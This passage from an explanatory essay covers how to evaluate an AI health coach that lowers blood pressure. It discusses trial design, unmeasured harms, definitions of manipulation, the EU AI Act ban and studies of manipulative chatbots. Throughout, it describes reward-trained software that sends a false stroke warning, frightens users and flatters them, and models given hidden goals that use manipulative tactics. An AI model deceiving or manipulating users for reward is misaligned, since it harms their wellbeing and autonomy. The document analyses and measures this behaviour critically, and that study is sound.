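The 9-point improvement has to be the average for everyone offered the coach. Suppose it covers only the people still using the app at the end, and the fifth who stopped using it improved by 5 points. The average for everyone offered the coach is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5, or 8.2, and the effect is 1.2 points. Randomising the offer and counting everyone removes selection and regression to the mean. But some people may still miss the final measurement, and the result doesn't show which of the coach's messages worked.

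Both groups also need the same measurement, taken outside the app. Many people's blood pressure is several points higher in a clinic than at home. If a nurse measured everyone at the start, but at the end measured only the controls while the coach's users sent in readings from home, a useless coach could easily appear to lower pressure by 2 points. Having a nurse measure both groups, without knowing who had the coach, prevents this. It also stops Ruth from taking three readings and submitting the lowest. It wouldn't catch a coach that had learned to remind people about their tablets mainly in the week before the nurse's visit.

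### Did the fall do people good?

Going by the drug trials mentioned earlier, a 2-point fall might prevent about 4% of heart attacks and strokes. That would be a good result for cheap software, but blood pressure is a surrogate for those outcomes, and the coach may have affected its users in other ways. The table gives invented results for a trial with 1,000 people in each group, 100 of them aged 80 or over.

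| | Coach | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in systolic pressure after six months | 9 points | 7 points |
| Anxiety score after six months, from 0 to 21 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Fell over or fainted during the six months, all ages | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Fell over or fainted, aged 80 or over | 12% | 6% |
| Fall in systolic pressure since the start, six months after the coach stopped | 7.5 points | 7 points |

Anxiety is a held-out outcome here because nobody paid for it or trained the software on it. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 1.2, so the coach is making people more anxious. Its training didn't discourage this, because the software got the same reward for a frightening message as for a calm one if both lowered pressure equally.

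A held-out outcome can reveal harm that the reward doesn't capture, but only if somebody thought to measure that harm. It also stops being held out once the company uses it to choose between versions. If engineers test 20 versions of the coach and release the one with the lowest anxiety scores, they may pick one that happens to reassure people just before the questionnaire. They would then need another measure to check whether it reduces anxiety.

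A trial can help with the question of benefit by measuring effects, but people have to weigh them. Ruth might gladly accept 0.8 points of anxiety in exchange for 2 points of blood pressure, but her sister, who already lies awake worrying about her heart, might not.

The last row of the table shows results after the company has withdrawn the coach. Half a point of the gain is left, and the interval of −0.8 to 1.8 includes zero. The coach could still help people while they use it, but the insurer would have to keep paying for it to maintain the gain. Following people after withdrawal can also detect dependence. If Ruth had stopped remembering her tablets because the coach always reminded her, she might end up worse off than the controls once it was gone. However, a six-month follow-up would miss any effects that took longer to appear.

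The rows on falls show why researchers should look separately at people who are easily harmed. Across all ages, 39 people in the coach group and 33 controls fell or fainted, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people aged 80 or over, 12 in the coach group and 6 controls did. The coach may be persuading frail people to take tablets that make them dizzy, but with only 100 people of this age in each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points lower with the coach to 14 higher. The company would need about 350 people of this age in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 6% to 12%.

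Researchers should choose these groups before they see the results, because testing many groups will produce false positives. Even if they plan carefully, they will miss people whose vulnerability nobody recorded, such as someone recovering from an eating disorder who takes diet advice much too far.

### What counts as manipulation?

None of these measurements shows whether the coach's methods were acceptable. Most people would object if the coach manipulated its users, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

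One influential definition treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition fits deception well, but it fits nagging and guilt trips less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out that a teenager who nags for a new phone is hiding nothing.

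The entry also discusses definitions based on reasoning. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine hypnosis does, hardly anything qualifies. If it includes every influence other than rational argument, it covers graphic pictures of diseased lungs and even dressing smartly for an interview. A more promising version treats manipulation as trickery that leaves someone with a faulty belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason. This covers deception and inducing undeserved guilt, but not plain nagging, so some philosophers add a second category for pressure that falls short of coercion.

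Some versions of the trickery account are difficult to apply to software, because they require the manipulator to know that the reasons it offers are bad. Michael Klenk's definition, which the entry also describes, avoids this problem. He argues that manipulators are careless about whether their method gives people good reasons to do what the manipulator wants. A system trained only on blood pressure readings fits this description quite well, because its reward for getting Ruth to take a tablet is the same whether the message gave her a good reason or a bad one.

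Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked for features that researchers could examine in an AI system, and settled on four:

- Incentive: the system earns more reward in training if it changes what people do, believe, want or feel. If frightening Ruth leads to lower readings, and lower readings lead to reward, the coach has an incentive to frighten her.
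- Intent: the system reliably acts on that incentive, through something like planning, and doesn't just stumble on the behaviour by chance.
- Covertness: people don't know what the system is trying to change in them, or how.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues see problems with each of these, so they do not offer them as a finished definition. A system may have an incentive that it never acts on, perhaps because it has too little data. Researchers have no agreed way to measure a system's intent. Some people know that an app uses AI but not what it rewards, and it isn't clear how much they would have to know before its influence stopped being covert. Measuring harm requires judging how people would have changed without the system and which changes are bad. Counting all deliberate influence as manipulation would avoid that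 judgement, but it would also mean that a program that chooses maths exercises for pupils manipulates them whenever it teaches them anything.

The table applies these ideas to four cases: Joan's step bonus with published terms, a 3 p.m. walking reminder from software that learns, a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups that flatters its users, and the false warning to Ruth.

| | Cash reward | Reminder | Flattering chatbot | False warning |
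|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Does it corrupt reasoning? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is there an incentive to change the person? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there intent? | Yes, the payer's | Probably | Hard to tell | Hard to tell |
| Does it cause harm? | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Perhaps not |

Engineers can't tell good influence from bad by checking for an incentive, because every column includes one. Checking is still useful, because they can change a reward before the system learns from it.

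Joan's cash reward doesn't seem manipulative, because she knows who is paying her and what for. The loss-framed payment in Patel's trial is less clear, because it relied on making the money feel like something to keep. Defenders of such framing are right that a payer has to describe the money somehow, but that doesn't justify every deliberate choice of description. The Stanford entry gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but a man still has no excuse for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. In Patel's trial, though, the terms were open and the employees had signed up for the aim, so calling the payment manipulative seems an overstatement.

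Joan can see the reminder but can't tell that the software has learned she gives in at 3 p.m. This would worry most people less than the flattery. Users can see flattery too, but Cheng and colleagues found that they often take it for an honest opinion.

The false warning is manipulative under any definition here that doesn't require a bad outcome. If a definition requires harm, a deception that lowers blood pressure might not count as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone. Many think it always counts against an action but can be outweighed by a good enough reason, as when someone tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

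The warning could even help Ruth do what she had already decided to do. The entry considers a similar case, in which a man manipulates a friend into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but it would be better to help her without manipulation if he could.

A trial can test whether the company could have helped Ruth honestly. The company could randomly assign users to either the normal coach or a version that sends only accurate messages. If both lower blood pressure equally, the company has no excuse for the false warnings. If the honest version does worse, the company learns how much the deception was contributing, but would still need to justify it. Detecting a difference of 1 point between the two versions would take about 3,500 people in each group, four times as many as detecting a difference of 2 points.

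### Are large payments to poor people coercive?

A cash reward can worry people even when it is offered openly. If a woman is behind on her rent and someone offers her $750 to stop smoking, she may seem to have no real choice. One definition in the Stanford entry, from Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, supports this worry by saying that coercion involves incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

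The reply is that coercion removes options, whereas an offer adds one. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. A mugger does this by making it dangerous to keep your wallet. The woman who turns down $750 still has every option she had before the offer. She may have had no good options to begin with, but the offer didn't cause that, and banning it would leave her poorer and still smoking.

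Nearly all the smokers offered money in the pragmatic trial went on smoking, so several hundred dollars didn't control what they did. This is weak evidence about how free they felt, because many of them weren't poor and nicotine is addictive.

The reply works only if people who refuse are no worse off. If a firm funds its discounts by charging all its staff more, a cleaner who declines is worse off than without the scheme. That is a penalty, and it is harder on the cleaner than on a manager. The objection is much more convincing against such schemes than against a gift card paid for by a research grant.

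A large payment can also tempt people to take risks. For example, someone who badly needs the money might starve herself before a weigh-in. Paying less would reduce this danger, but so would paying for something safer, such as attending sessions or passing a cotinine test.

### Telling people how they were influenced

Covertness is the only feature of manipulation that a company can test by removing it. After the trial, the company could tell users what the coach had learned about them, show them the messages it sent, explain why it sent them, and ask whether they want the coach to continue in the same way.

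Suppose 665 of the 1,000 users say yes. The company then checks the messages and finds that 300 of the users had received at least one exaggerated warning. Of those 300, only 105 (35%) approve, compared with 560 (80%) of the other 700. The company should therefore stop the warnings, even though two-thirds of its users endorse the coach as a whole.

Asking people in this way reveals influence they object to once they understand it. But some will agree out of politeness, or because they are grateful that their blood pressure is down. Others may approve because the software has changed what they want, as in the example of Joan's evenings with the chatbot. The company also writes the explanation, and has a reason to make it sound pleasant.

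Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people beforehand, for instance how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. Ruth might say in January that she wants the coach to nag her, as people sometimes ask a friend to do. That would be meaningful consent to nagging, but not to false statements about strokes, unless the company had asked about those too.

A company could go further and explain how the coach works to a random half of users before they start. If the coach lowers pressure by 2 points among users who weren't told and not at all among those who were, its effect depends on users not knowing how it works. A false warning would probably fail this test, while a well-timed reminder would probably pass. Nagging might pass too, so passing doesn't prove that a method is acceptable.

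Researchers have begun to test disclosure during conversations. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out manipulative tactics to people as they talk to a chatbot with a hidden aim. The study measures how their beliefs change to judge whether the disclosure protects them. It builds on earlier work in which chatbots with hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs during ordinary advice conversations.

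### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban is the first of nine prohibited practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

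All four of these conditions must hold before the ban applies:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

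The main guidance is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025). It isn't binding. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under these guidelines, a company can break the ban without anyone intending to manipulate. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get better human feedback. So the maker of the blood pressure coach couldn't defend itself just by showing that no engineer wrote the warning to Ruth. Its defence would be stronger if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

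The fourth condition excludes a lot. Ruth's warning seems to meet the first three, but if it only got her to take tablets that her doctor had prescribed, it probably didn't cause significant harm, and the ban would not apply even though the warning was false. If similar messages led people in their eighties to take too many tablets and fall, the ban might well apply. Most of the flattery that researchers have measured would also be hard to prosecute. Making people slightly less willing to apologise is worrying across millions of users, but it is probably not a significant harm to any one of them. By contrast, *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives chatbots that promote self-harm as an example of a banned practice.

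The Commission tells authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the highest fines. Other European laws on consumer protection and product safety still apply, so a false health warning that the bans don't cover may be illegal under those laws.

A second ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of insurance pricing that exploits poorer customers' circumstances to charge them more. On that reading, an incentive scheme runs more legal risk by charging people who don't join than by rewarding those who do.

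American law on deceptive trading mostly doesn't require proof of intent either, though Carroll and colleagues report that courts still treat intent as important evidence. They also say that courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advertisement, which is hard to judge when software writes a message for one person at a particular moment. The company may also be unable to recover every message it sent.

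### What evaluators have measured

Evaluators can't ethically cause people significant harm to find out whether a model would. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, as a stand-in for harmful outcomes, whether people changed their beliefs or actions. They call the use of manipulative tactics process harm because it undermines people's reasoning whether or not the tactics work.

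Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, two fictional investment funds or two fictional food supplements. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first group talked to a version of the model that had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one side and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The second talked to a version with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The third read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

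Participants could then act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus to invest in the fund or try the supplement. This improves on studies that only ask for opinions, because participants believed the money was real.

| Subject | Model compared with cards | Effect of telling the model to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people changed their beliefs or signed a petition | No significant difference |
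| Investment | More people changed their beliefs or invested their bonus | More people strengthened an existing belief |
| Supplements | Mixed, with no significant effect on actions | More people switched sides |

In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions called for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The model used them about three and a half times as often but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to make facts up became no more convincing. Evaluators therefore can't use the number of manipulative replies to estimate how much a model changes people's minds, or assume that a persuasive model is manipulating people.

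Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups with more. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the individual tactics, so these correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences. For example, the model may have tried fear on people who were already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped. The researchers also didn't correct these results for the number of tests.

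The comparison with cards can similarly show whether a conversation influenced people, but not how much of that influence was manipulation. A conversation holds people's attention and lets them get answers to their questions, so it could change their minds through good explanations. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure persuasive efficacy. The invented funds and supplements also had no right answer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone ended up with a worse belief.

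Other evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use no human participants. Akbulut and colleagues describe several, including DarkBench, which tests for behaviours such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking, and PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse to persuade people unethically. Such tests are cheap enough to run on every new version of a model. They can show that a model produces manipulative text, but not whether that text changes anyone's mind. Results from simulated users can also be misleading, because in Akbulut and colleagues' study the model used more manipulative tactics with simulated people than with real ones.

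Results from one setting may not carry over to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and Gemini 3 Pro was much more effective on investments than on supplements. The weak results on supplements should give the maker of a blood pressure coach little reassurance. The conversations could be as short as five exchanges, and the model's developers hadn't trained it on which messages worked with those people, whereas the coach would have months of each user's readings to learn from.
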